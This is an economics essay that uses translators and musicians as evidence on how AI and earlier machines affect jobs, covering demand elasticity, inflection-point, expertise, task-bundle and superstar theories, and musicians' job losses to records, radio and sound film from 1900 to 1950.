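# Translators and musicians as evidence on how AI affects jobs

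## Translators, musicians and the claim that machines help workers

Machines began to imitate the skilled work of translators and musicians long before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Translators have had usable translation software since the 2000s, and musicians have competed with machines that replace live playing since the early twentieth century. Few skilled occupations have such a long record of this kind, so people who argue about AI and jobs often cite these two. Some cite them as cases of displacement, in which machines take over paid work and demand for the people who did it falls. Others cite them as cases of augmentation, in which machines make workers more productive and demand for them, or their pay, rises.

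Recorded music is used as an example both for and against the claim that machines help workers. Dror Poleg, in *Who Will Get Canned in 2026?*, warns today's workers about the cinema musicians who lost their jobs when films acquired soundtracks. Ken Perlin, in *Two examples*, reassures them by describing musicians who became famous through recordings and then got more concerts. Both stories are true, but they are about different musicians. According to Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music*, studio players in Hollywood in 1929 were earning more than ever from the same recordings that put cinema players elsewhere out of work.

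### The two occupations

Translators work with written text, while interpreters work with speech or sign language. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes these skills in its profile *Interpreters and Translators* but counts both groups as one occupation. The official employment figure can therefore rise when hospitals hire interpreters, even in a year when translators of instruction manuals are losing work.

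Translation is known as a freelance trade, and some branches of it are. Most people who subtitle and dub films and television in Europe work freelance, according to *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* by Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas. In the United States, only 28 percent of interpreters and translators were self-employed in 2025. Part of the gap is probably due to staff interpreters, since schools and hospitals alone provide 22 percent of the jobs. Freelancers often get their work from agencies, which take an order from a client, pass it to a translator and set the rate. An agency can decide to run a text through a machine first and pay the freelancer only to correct the draft. This is called post-editing, and it usually pays less than translating from scratch.

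Musicians earn money from live performance, session work (playing on other people's recordings) and royalties, which copyright holders collect when someone uses their music. In the US, 47 percent were self-employed in 2024, and churches, civic groups and similar organisations employed another 35 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers*. In Britain, 72 percent are self-employed and 53 percent need income from outside music, according to the *Musicians Census Financial Insight Report* (2023). Figures on royalties are poor, and a UK government research report on musicians' earnings in the streaming era notes wide agreement that public evidence is lacking.

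Musicians have faced a series of machines: records, radio, sound film, synthesizers and now software that generates whole songs from a written prompt.

### A short history of machine translation

Researchers have tried to make computers translate since the 1950s, at first by writing out dictionaries and grammar rules, but the results stayed weak for decades. In 2001, Google began offering translation between English and eight other languages, using the best commercial system it could get. Franz Och, a researcher who later joined the project, recalled in Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) that the quality "wasn't very good".

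Och's team replaced that system with a statistical one, which learned from large collections of text which phrases in one language tend to match which phrases in another, and how often words follow each other. It used these patterns to pick a likely translation. Early on, Google needed 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later the system took less than a second per sentence, and Google announced the public version on 28 April 2006. Och estimated that by 2012 it translated in about a day as much text as all the world's professional translators produced in a year.

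Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. In 2016 Google switched to neural machine translation, in which a neural network trained on paired texts produces the whole sentence instead of assembling it from phrases. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a general chatbot, but it translates well. It runs on the transformer, a network design that Google first used for translation. Google now runs Translate on its own Gemini models, and Yao (2026) reports in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that more than a billion people use its translation tools to translate around a trillion words a month.

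Figures on translators' jobs that stop in 2015 reflect competition with phrase-matching systems, and those that stop in 2021 predate chatbots. Neither set is enough to determine how translators fare against the software of 2026.

### The complementarity claim

The complementarity claim is that a technology will help workers in an occupation more than it displaces them. People have made this claim about translators since translation software became good. Och wrote in 2012 that, as machines helped people hold more global conversations, translation experts would be "more crucial than ever". When Google announced that its upgraded Translate was nearly as accurate as human translators, The Week's *No, robots won't take your job* responded that AI would make jobs better, not obsolete.

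The fullest version of this claim comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023). He gave two reasons why software had not put many translators out of work. First, people still translate better in specialised fields such as law and medicine, where mistakes can have serious consequences. A legal translator in Spain told him that Spanish has 20 or 30 ways to render the legal term "trust", and that choosing among them takes knowledge of both countries' law. Second, having a person correct a machine's draft costs about 40 percent less than ordinary translation, and customers have used the savings to have more text translated. On this account, translators earn less per word but translate more words per hour.

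In June 2024 Greg Rosalsky of NPR's *Planet Money* asked in a headline, *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?* He pointed to official US figures showing that the occupation grew by almost half between 2008 and 2018. His explanations overlap with Lee's, but he adds that US civil rights rules oblige bodies such as courts and schools to provide language services. Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning company Duolingo, told him that combining people and computers had made translation faster and cheaper, and that "there's a lot more demand" as a result. The economist Andrew McAfee has since used translators to argue that people will remain necessary, in an essay that Kripa and Shekar (2024) summarise in *AI, Automation, and Translation Jobs*. In June 2026 Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, told an audience at the city's book fair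 that AI could not yet replace human translators, as Fan (樊文扬, 2026) reported in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?").

The claim depends on two assumptions, and either could fail. The first is that machines remain worse than specialists, which may stop being true as they improve. The second is that lower prices lead clients to buy much more translation. If software lets translators work two-thirds faster, clients must buy two-thirds more text just to keep the same people busy for the same hours. Lee reported that the hybrid services were growing faster than conventional translation, but his essay doesn't show whether the growth was that large.

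His own verdict was also more modest than the claim people take from it. He wrote that software had not been catastrophic for translators but seemed to be pushing their wages down. In the *Planet Money* piece, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu agreed with Rosalsky that the machines were not good enough to do the job alone, but he expected most translators' incomes to fall because a flood of cheap supply lowers the price. A headcount can show that the jobs still exist, but not that the machines helped the people who hold them.

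Two years later a Financial Times newsletter, *How AI has de-skilled translation*, portrayed translation as an occupation in decline, with fewer jobs, lower relative pay and duller work. It described what economists call hollowing out, in which an occupation survives in name while its pay, skilled content or middle-ranking jobs shrink.

### Five things to measure

Much of this quarrel comes from people measuring different things and calling all of them "the effect on translators". It helps to separate five.

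Journalists quote the number of jobs most often, because statistical agencies publish it every year. It is a coarse measure, since a translator who has lost half her clients may still count as one employed translator.

Figures for hourly pay are harder to find. Clients pay freelance translators by the word, or by the minute of video for subtitles, so hourly pay depends on speed as well as on the rate. If the rate per word falls by 40 percent, a translator has to work two-thirds faster to earn the same amount per hour. Many of the translators Lee interviewed said that correcting a bad machine draft took them longer than translating from scratch. Official American wage figures leave out self-employed translators and musicians. American musicians with employers earned a median of $42.45 an hour in 2024, compared with $23.80 for all workers, but many of them find only part-time or occasional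 work.

The volume of work that clients buy, measured in words, recordings, performances or money, can rise while the human share of it falls. Lee cites an estimate by the research firm CSA that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2022, but that revenue includes what agencies and software firms kept. In China, by contrast, the number of people working as translators grew by 0.9 percent a year, according to Peng in Fan's account, although the industry's output shrank in 2025. Peng added that the output figure omits technology companies selling AI translation, so it is uncertain whether output shrank.

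A job's skilled content is the share of it that uses the skills the worker trained for. Deciding how a joke should sound in Czech uses more of a subtitler's skill than checking whether a machine has dropped a line. Lee compares translation with taxi driving, where phone navigation made knowledge of the streets less valuable and allowed people without it to become drivers. Payroll statistics don't measure changes like that, so researchers have to ask workers. Penet, Walker and Lambert surveyed 216 freelance translators in the UK and assessed the results against a European framework for job quality.

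The last distinction is between incumbents, the people already in an occupation when the technology arrives, and later entrants. Averages combine the two groups. Suppose five translators earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000. The median, the income of the person in the middle, is $60,000. If two newcomers join at $30,000 each, doing cheap work that nobody would have ordered before, the median drops to $50,000 even though none of the original five earns less. A reader of Lee's essay fairly raised this objection to his wage figures. But the median would also drop to $50,000 if no new work had appeared, the $80,000 translator had quit in disgust and a beginner had taken over her clients for $40,000.

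These measures need not move together. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain why employment and wages can move in opposite directions. If a tool takes over the easier part of a job, fewer people can do the work that remains, which can raise their pay. A tool that lets many more people do expert work can enlarge the occupation while lowering its wages.

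### How researchers separate the machine from everything else

Even a perfect record of all five measures would only describe what happened. Showing that translation software caused it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the software. Rosalsky attributes the strong growth in American translation jobs up to 2018 largely to globalization. The occupation might have grown even faster if Google Translate had never existed.

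Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate a technology's effect. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the technology did not reach. In an invented example, a website lists 1,000 jobs a month for Spanish translators and 1,000 for Icelandic translators. A program then comes out that handles Spanish well and Icelandic badly. A year later, the site lists 1,050 Spanish jobs and 1,200 Icelandic jobs a month. If Spanish listings would otherwise have grown as much as Icelandic ones, the program reduced them by 150 a month. Someone who looked only at the Spanish listings could miss this loss, because they rose by 50.

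The conclusion depends on that "if", which may not hold. Spanish and Icelandic may already have been following different trends, or Spanish translators may have moved into a third language and disturbed the market there. Researchers therefore look for sudden changes that the workers did not cause, called natural experiments. Google's switch to neural translation is one. Plausibly Exogenous (2024), a newsletter on research designs, lists a study by Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal that used the switch to estimate the effect on demand for human translators.

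Sometimes researchers cannot cleanly compare jobs before and after a technology arrives, because people took it up gradually and more in some places than in others. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes faced this problem when they compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after the Google Translate app appeared. They found fewer translators employed where people used Google Translate more, but people may use it more because translators are already scarce. So they added an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects the outcome only by changing how much people use the technology. In a made-up example, geography gives one town a good phone signal and its neighbour a bad one. If the town with the good signal then loses translators, the app is the likely cause. However, a good signal may also attract companies that need translators, and no test can fully rule out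 such other effects.

Randomised trials avoid these difficulties by giving the tool to some workers, chosen at random, and not to others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent from AI tools in controlled trials, and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments in real workplaces. Such trials can measure speed clearly but not employment, because the clients who would decide whether to buy more work, or to pay less for it, are not part of the experiment. Freelance websites do record what clients buy and offer to pay, but only for their part of the market. Job advertisements, which the OECD's *Not lost in translation* used to follow demand for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, reflect demand from employers and largely miss freelancers. Surveys can cover the skilled parts of the work, but they usually lack a comparison group, and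 a survey of working translators leaves out everyone who has already left the profession.

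## When a tool raises demand for a worker and when it lowers it

A translator who doubles her output per hour may end up with more paid work or less. Economists have several theories about what decides this, and five apply to translators and musicians. Each focuses on a different outcome, such as hours, pay or the gap between the best-paid workers and the rest, so more than one can be right.

### How much more customers buy

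During the nineteenth century, the hourly output of American cotton workers rose nearly thirtyfold. The mills still needed more workers, because people were using a hundred times as much cotton cloth. Steelworks and car plants later expanded in a similar way. Then all three industries shed jobs while productivity kept rising. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition explains part of that loss.

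The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains both the rise and the fall by demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a tool multiplies output per hour by *g*. Hourly wages stay the same, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level. If the elasticity is *ε*, customers buy *g*^*ε* times as much. Each unit now takes only 1/*g* of the labour, so

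new hours ÷ old hours = *g*^(*ε* − 1)

If a tool doubles output per hour and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much, and the work takes 0.71 of the old hours. At an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much, and hours rise to 1.41 times the old level. At an elasticity of 1, hours stay the same. A more powerful tool makes the change in hours larger but doesn't alter its direction, which is why Bessen rejects the common view that faster technical change must destroy more jobs.

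The formula also applies to the post-editing prices Lee reported. A price cut of 40 percent corresponds to a *g* of about 1.67. At an elasticity of 0.5, clients order 29 percent more text and translators' hours fall by 23 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, hours rise by 29 percent. Clients buy more translation in both cases, so the growth Lee reported is consistent with either elasticity.

In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) finds that elasticity changes over time. By his rough estimates, it fell from 2.13 to 0.02 for cotton between 1810 and 1995, from 3.49 to 0.16 for steel between 1860 and 1982, and from 6.77 to 0.15 for cars between 1910 and 2007. He argues that this happens because people value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, people have many uses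 for it that they can't afford, so a price cut raises sales a lot. Once they have both, another price cut changes sales little. Bessen expects today's technologies to shrink some industries and enlarge others for the same reason.

On this account, translators should gain hours while clients still have large amounts of text that they would translate at a lower price, and lose hours once most of that text is done. For musicians, the closest equivalent to output per hour is the number of people who hear an hour of playing. If one recording session replaces a hundred live performances, *g* is 100, and hours of playing fall to a tenth of their previous level if the elasticity is 0.5 or rise tenfold if it is 1.5. People have limited time to listen, so the elasticity probably falls eventually. Record prices may also fall less than costs, because copyright lets the seller charge more.

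Three conditions limit the formula. If an agency pays its translators less but charges its clients the same, clients have no reason to order more, and translators' hours shrink whatever the elasticity. The formula also requires that no close substitute is getting much cheaper at the same time. Bessen states this assumption for cloth, but it is doubtful for translation, where clients can use raw machine output for free. Finally, if machines take over an entire occupation, demand for its product no longer creates work for people. Bessen thought this was rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. He limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because he expected AI to eventually replace many more occupations completely.

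### The inflection point

Some clients stop hiring anyone and use the tool themselves. Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong include these clients in their model of freelance work in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023).

In the model, *n* freelancers sell the same service, and AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job, from none (0) to all (1). A rise in *a* has two effects. It cuts the freelancer's cost of completing a job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. It also shrinks the market, because clients who understand AI replace freelancers with it. The price of a job is

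*p* = *S*(*a*) − *b* × (total number of jobs sold)

Here *S*(*a*) is the highest price any client would pay, which falls as AI improves, and *b* is how much the price drops for each extra job offered. Each freelancer decides how many jobs to take on, given how many the others take. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Suppose one freelancer sells *q* jobs and the others together sell *Q*. Her profit is *q* × [*S*(*a*) − *b*(*Q* + *q*) − (1 − *a*)*c*]. It peaks where a little more work would add nothing, which happens when *S*(*a*) − *bQ* − 2*bq* − (1 − *a*)*c* = 0. Since all the freelancers are alike, *Q* equals (*n* − 1)*q*, and therefore

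*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)]

As AI improves, lower costs raise *q* at a constant rate, while the loss of clients reduces it at a rate that depends on the slope of *S*, *S*′(*a*). The two effects cancel at the inflection point, where *S*′(*a*) = −*c*. Each improvement in AI brings freelancers more jobs and profit before that point and less of both after it. Profit moves with the number of jobs because the price exceeds the cost of a job by *bq*, so each freelancer's profit is *bq*².

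For example, suppose there are nine freelancers, with *S* = 100 − 60*a*², *c* = 30 and *b* = 1. The slope of *S* is −120*a*, which equals −30 when *a* is 0.25.

| Share of tasks AI can do (*a*) | Jobs per freelancer (*q*) | Price per job | Revenue per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 37.0 | 259 | 49.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.375 | 29.9 | 220 | 54.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 22.0 | 154 | 49.0 |
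| 0.8 | 5.56 | 11.6 | 64 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16 | 16.0 |

Profit rises until AI can do a quarter of the tasks, but revenue falls from the start. In Bessen's formula, a one percent cut from the opening price of 37 brings only about 0.6 percent more jobs, so clients spend less in total. Freelance websites record what clients pay but not the time and effort a job takes, so falling revenue on such a site is weak evidence that AI has passed the inflection point. Qiao, Rui and Xiong prove only that revenue must fall beyond that point, and leave open what it does before. The number of jobs is a better signal, although a freelancer with more jobs may work fewer hours. If *c* consists entirely of her time, then at *a* = 0.25 she completes 5 percent more jobs in 21 percent less time.

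In the last row, people still sell four jobs each even though AI can do everything, because the example includes some clients who never switch to the machine. A different *S* would remove those clients.

The model also keeps the number of freelancers fixed, and the gains before the inflection point depend heavily on this assumption. If the improvement to *a* = 0.25 attracts one newcomer, each of the ten freelancers gets 6.7 jobs and a profit of about 45, which is less than the original nine each earned without AI. Departures have the opposite effect. If two of the nine leave when *a* reaches 0.8, the remaining seven get almost seven jobs each again, so data on their workload would look healthy even though the price is about a third of what it was.

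The prediction that gains come first and losses later depends on the shape of *S*. The model assumes that *S* is concave, so clients leave slowly at first and faster as AI improves. Qiao, Rui and Xiong defend this by arguing that satisfied clients recommend AI to others, that know-how spreads, and that companies develop specialised software as the technology matures. But the clients who care least about quality might leave first, while the demanding ones hold out. If *S* is 100 − 60(2*a* − *a*²), it falls from 100 to 40 as before, but most of the fall comes early. Jobs per freelancer then drop from 7 to about 3.6 at *a* = 0.75, and recover to 4 at the end. The translation market could look more like this, since bargain hunters accepted rough machine output years ago while law firms still pay for human translators.

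Qiao, Rui and Xiong concede that their model makes no quantitative predictions, and nobody has directly measured *a* for a real job, but the order of events the model predicts can be tested. Using data from one freelance platform, they estimated that ChatGPT had passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development. They argue that an occupation cannot return to the earlier phase unless AI gets worse.

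### Which part of the job the machine takes

If a single newcomer can wipe out the gain, it matters whether a tool makes an occupation easier to enter. David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) base their theory in *Expertise* on this point. They assume that each worker must do every task in the job that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who is qualified. Automating the easy tasks therefore raises pay and narrows entry, and automating the hard tasks does the reverse.

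Earlier research often sorted tasks by whether they were routine, meaning that a programmer could write rules for them. Autor and Thompson argue that this is not enough to predict pay, because a routine task can be the easiest part of one job and the hardest part of another. In their example, computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who were left with solving problems and making decisions. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and were left with counting, weighing and shelving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

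They then tested the idea on 303 occupations, comparing official descriptions of each job from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had gone and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer and more specialised words. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay tended to fall and employment tended to grow relative to the rest of the economy. The reverse tended to happen in occupations that lost inexpert tasks.

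The figures for accounting clerks have another possible explanation, which Autor and Thompson acknowledge. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, so employment can't fall simply because customers don't want more. If the real elasticity is lower, Bessen's theory also predicts fewer accounting clerks, with no change in who qualifies. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, whatever the expertise involved. If machines take over many of translators' tasks, including the hardest, the loss of tasks would push employment down while easier entry would push it up. The prediction for employment is therefore less firm than the prediction for pay.

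The same software can have opposite effects on different translators. A legal translator may use it to look up terms and type a first version, then decide herself how a concept from one country's law should read in another's. By this theory, fewer people should be able to do her job, and her pay should rise. For someone who translates instruction manuals, the software may do the translating while he checks numbers and product names. More people could do that, so his pay should fall. But it is hard to judge which tasks require expertise. Correcting a fluent draft with one serious error in it may take more knowledge of both languages than writing a plain version from scratch, even if agencies pay less for it.

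Software that corrects pitch or timing makes playing technique less necessary for recording music. In Autor and Thompson's model, newcomers gain and incumbents lose when an expertise barrier falls, which implies that more people will make recordings and that those who spent years acquiring the technique will earn less. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), their less technical account of the theory and AI, adds that the same technology can open up some occupations while raising the barriers to elite ones.

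Licences can delay the effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that where the law requires a certificate, AI can enlarge the pool of qualified people only indirectly, for example by making exams easier to prepare for. A court that accepts only certified interpreters will not gain more of them just because software has improved. They also criticise task models in general for comparing the economy before and after a change but ignoring the transition, when displaced workers may be unemployed or lack the skills for a new job.

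### Whether the job comes apart

Autor and Thompson assume that a worker must do all the remaining tasks in a job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) consider jobs that a client can split up. In their two-task model, AI can either help a person with one task inside the existing job or do that task alone while a person does the other. Which of these happens depends on the cost of separating the tasks.

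If a job's tasks are easy to separate, the bundle is weak. AI takes one task and the human job becomes narrower. People then lose work if demand for the product is inelastic enough, so Bessen's elasticity still matters here. If the tasks are hard to separate, the bundle is strong. AI makes the worker better at the job but can't remove her from it, and she keeps her share of the revenue. Because "labour markets price jobs, not tasks", as Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* puts it, counting the tasks that AI can do is a poor way to predict who will lose work.

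In a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, Luis Garicano described what can keep a job's tasks bundled together. Workers may have to coordinate actions in time, one task may teach them things they need for another, or clients may be able to judge only the combined result. His example was radiologists, who analyse images, which AI does well, but also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases, and who remain among the best-paid medical specialists. He expects the price of a task to collapse when it stands alone and clients can easily check the result, unless demand, regulation or a preference for human work protects it.

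Much written translation looks like a weak bundle of tasks, since agencies already split it into a machine draft and a human correction, and the freelancer never needs to meet the client. A hospital interpreter's work is harder to divide because it involves listening, speaking, noticing confusion and asking the doctor to rephrase, all in one conversation. Musicians' work varies in a similar way. An advertiser who needs thirty seconds of background piano can buy the music without hiring a pianist, but a couple booking a wedding band want musicians who will slow down when they see that the dancers are tired.

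Garicano told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that translators "haven't dropped" in number, and offered this as evidence that AI has so far complemented workers more than it has replaced them. But headcount is a poor test of the bundle theory, because a weak bundle can narrow translators' jobs and cut their share of revenue without reducing how many of them there are.

Strong bundles may also protect only some of the people in a trade. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that protecting a bundle can save the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In a translation agency, a senior translator who revises drafts could keep her job while the junior who wrote them loses his. Looking only at her job would make it seem that AI complements translators in general.

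Bundles also change. Gans argues that AI can lead firms to regroup tasks without automating any of them, by making it easier to hand work over without losing context. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, provides some evidence of regrouping. It found that job advertisements involving AI combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI arrived. Both companies have a commercial interest in this work, and the comparison is descriptive. Still, it suggests that a strong bundle could weaken or a weak one could strengthen.

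### One performance for everybody

The theories discussed so far treat workers in an occupation as alike or rank them by what they are qualified to do. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why a few people in some occupations earn far more than others who are nearly as good. First, customers don't consider several mediocre performances a substitute for one excellent one. Second, in some trades a performer can serve a much larger audience with little extra effort. A pianist works about as hard on a recording that sells a million copies as on one that sells a thousand. When both conditions hold, small differences in talent become large differences in income. Rosen observed that the market for classical music had never been larger, yet only a few hundred soloists on any given instrument worked full time.

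A made-up case shows how a technology could create such a market. A hundred towns each have one pianist and 500 listeners who pay $2 a week to hear him, so each pianist earns $1,000 a week. Then recordings of the best pianist go on sale for $1 a week, and four-fifths of the listeners in every town switch to them. Each pianist now earns $200 a week from the remaining listeners, and the best one also takes in $40,000 a week from recordings, before the cost of making and selling them. Listeners' total weekly spending falls from $100,000 to $60,000, so the pianists' average income falls from $1,000 to $600. The best pianist takes in about forty times as much as before, and the other ninety-nine have lost 80 percent of their income.

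The same machine can therefore produce both the recording stars Perlin describes and the unemployed cinema musicians Poleg describes. Total spending on music can hide the losses. If every listener had switched at a higher price, spending could have risen while almost every pianist lost his living.

Translators seem less likely than musicians to become superstars. One translation of a novel can serve every reader, but publishers usually choose a book for its author, and most translators' names sell few copies. A contract translator can't resell last week's work to a new client, as a singer can resell a recording. Translation software, however, can serve everyone at little extra cost. If it becomes good enough, the large income that Rosen's theory predicts for the winner would go to the company that owns the software rather than to any translator.

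### Predictions and tests

| Theory | Prediction for translators | Prediction for musicians | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity | Hours rise while clients have much text they can't afford to translate, then fall once they have what they want. | Recording adds hours of playing while listeners want much more music, and cuts them later. | Hours fall from the first price cuts, although clients still have large unmet needs and no cheap substitute. |
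| Inflection point | Jobs and profit per freelancer rise with early improvements in AI and fall with later ones. | The same sequence, with the turn at a different level of AI ability. | Jobs per freelancer fall after one improvement and rise after a later one, while the number of freelancers stays the same. |
| Expertise | Pay falls and entry widens where software does the hardest tasks. Pay rises and entry narrows where it does the easiest. | Pay falls and more people record music where software replaces playing technique. | Software takes over the hardest tasks, and pay rises relative to other occupations. |
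| Task bundles | Translators of text that agencies can easily split into draft and correction lose share. Live interpreters keep theirs. | Makers of background recordings lose share. Performers who respond to an audience keep theirs. | Where AI is equally capable, people in jobs that are costly to split lose as much as people in jobs that are cheap to split. |
| Superstar markets | Incomes among translators spread little, and the large gains go to owners of software. | A few performers earn far more, and many others lose work. | Recordings reach a mass audience, and the gap between top and ordinary musicians does not widen. |

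## Musicians against records, radio and sound film, 1900 to 1950

If the superstar theory is right, recordings should enrich a few musicians and leave many others unable to make a living. American musicians faced competition from the phonograph, radio and sound film between 1900 and 1950. Sound film did the most damage. In the two years when most cinemas installed sound equipment, half of the theatre musicians in the American union lost their jobs, while a few hundred players in Hollywood recorded the music that replaced live playing.

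The main scholarly account of these decades is *Stage to Studio* (1996) by the historian James Kraft. He calls the effect of records, radio and sound film on working musicians as a group "devastating", according to *A New Sound of Music*, a review of the book in H-Soz-Kult. Kraft studied musicians who earned most of their income in commercial venues such as cinemas, hotels and radio stations, and left out part-time and symphony players. Brooks (1997), who writes on the history of the record industry, found many factual errors in Kraft's pages on early recording. For example, Kraft lists Brunswick among the four big labels at the start of the First World War, but the company launched its American label only in 1920. Brooks judged the book much stronger on the union's battles of the 1940s.

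### Records and silent film

Recorded music reached the public in the 1890s, but for about two decades it took little work from live musicians. Brooks writes that vaudeville, the variety theatre of the time, kept booming until radio arrived. Record players were still expensive in the 1920s, and most musicians lived from live performance, according to Mauri's *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star*. Few of the people who made the records became rich. Charles Prince, who led the Columbia company's studio orchestra for 25 years, worked as a music teacher in old age, while Columbia's founder, Edward Easton, died a millionaire.

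Silent film created work for musicians. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), wrote in *President Weber's Annual Report* (1931) that cinemas at first tried showing films without music, but audiences missed the glamour of the theatre, and owners began to hire players. Before the film industry developed, hardly one professional musician in ten worked in a theatre. By the start of 1928 about a third did, or some 20,000 of the 60,000 union members in the United States and Canada who made their living from music alone. Kraft's estimate is lower, at about a quarter of all professional instrumentalists, perhaps because he includes players outside the union. He adds that cinema musicians earned considerably more than other skilled workers.

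Demand for cinema organists at first far exceeded supply, so people trained for the work. By the time sound film arrived there were plenty of them, and Weber wrote that they suffered badly. Many of the musicians who lost their jobs to sound film had those jobs because of an earlier technology, the film projector.

### Radio in town and country

The first licensed commercial radio station went on the air in Pittsburgh in November 1920. By 1930, radio signals reached areas where 88 percent of Americans lived. Anyone with a set could listen for free, so musicians had reason to fear losing their audiences. But stations also hired musicians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) published Weber's estimate that 500 to 600 of them earned a living from broadcasting, not counting the stars. Hearing a dance band at home might also make listeners want to go out and dance to one.

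Caterina Mauri tried to find out which effect was larger. She used complete 1920 and 1930 census records for 3,063 American counties, because the 1930 census asked households whether they owned a radio. Counties with more radios had slightly fewer musicians in 1930, even after she allowed for the number they had in 1920, population density, unemployment and other differences. That alone doesn't show that radio drove musicians away, because people may have bought radios when live music in their county was already disappearing.

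Mauri therefore used soil and terrain as an instrumental variable for radio ownership. AM signals, the only kind that stations broadcast at the time, carry farther over ground that conducts electricity well than over poorly conducting ground or mountains. She drew 100 lines outwards from the centre of each county and calculated how far along each line a standard transmitter could be and still reach the county. She then joined the farthest points and used the land area inside as her measure of reception. The measure predicted radio ownership well, and local taste in music could not have influenced it.

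With this method, the average effect of radio was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the effect varied with how urban a county was. Radio raised the share of musicians in the population in counties where 30 to 40 percent of people lived in urban areas. It reduced the share where more than 80 percent did, and had little or no effect in the most rural counties. Mauri's explanation is that city people already had plenty of live music and used radio as a cheap substitute, while in smaller places radio created a taste for professional playing that people had seldom heard.

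Her figures for musicians look ten times too high. She puts musicians at 0.94 percent of the population in 1920 and 1.1 percent in 1930. With about 123 million people in the country in 1930, 1.1 percent would be 1.35 million musicians, but Weber's whole union, including Canadians and part-timers, had about 140,000 members. The figures make sense as musicians per thousand people, which gives about 135,000 in 1930. If her regressions use the same scale, her effects are also ten times too large in absolute terms, but their direction and their size relative to the number of musicians stay the same. On the corrected scale, ten percentage points more radio ownership would remove about 5 musicians per 100,000 people in a county that was 90 percent urban and add 2.5 in a county that was half urban. The national average was 110 per 100,000.

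The difference between town and country is also less certain than the average effect. Mauri estimated it with a flexible curve that has four radio terms, none of which is statistically significant on its own, though they could still be jointly significant. When she instead let the effect of radio change in a straight line with the urban share, she found no difference. Sound film complicates the estimate further, because by 1930 it had begun to replace musicians in city cinemas. If cities with poor reception installed it sooner or later than others, Mauri's urban estimate mixes the effects of the two technologies. That is possible because her reception measure counts only land, so it tends to give low scores to coastal cities, which may have differed from inland cities in other ways.

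### The end of the cinema orchestra

*Don Juan*, the first film with a synchronised score, appeared in August 1926, and *The Jazz Singer* followed in 1927. The United States had only 140 sound machines in August 1927. Some 1,300 theatres had the equipment by January 1929, and two years later 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The Bureau concluded that the recorded scores of these "talkies" eliminated far more jobs than the recorded speech. Sound equipment cost a theater owner $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost close to $50,000 a year, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), a union magazine's paraphrase of work by the historian Robin Kelley. At those prices, an owner who dismissed such an orchestra would recover the cost of the equipment in two to four months.

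Whether a cinema still needed its musicians after sound film arrived depended on what else it offered. The grandest cinemas put on a vaudeville show and a concert by 50 to 75 players as well as the film, and many others had stage acts. These theatres still needed an orchestra for the live part of the programme, much as the theory of task bundles would predict. Most cinemas showed only films, and their one to seven musicians had nothing left to do.

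The union delayed the layoffs in some places. In St Louis in 1927, it won seven weeks' full pay for cinema musicians who did not play. After a bombing at a picketed theatre near the city in February 1928, the owners of a local chain agreed to stop dismissing whole orchestras, and one of their theatres kept seven musicians on a week's pay to play for two or three minutes between films. This account comes from *Labor Troubles*, a film history chapter that relies heavily on *Film Daily*, a trade paper for cinema owners. By August 1928, most musicians had settled for the old pay scale with smaller orchestras. The St Louis players ended their dispute in December 1929 with a few face-saving concessions.

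### Counting the losses

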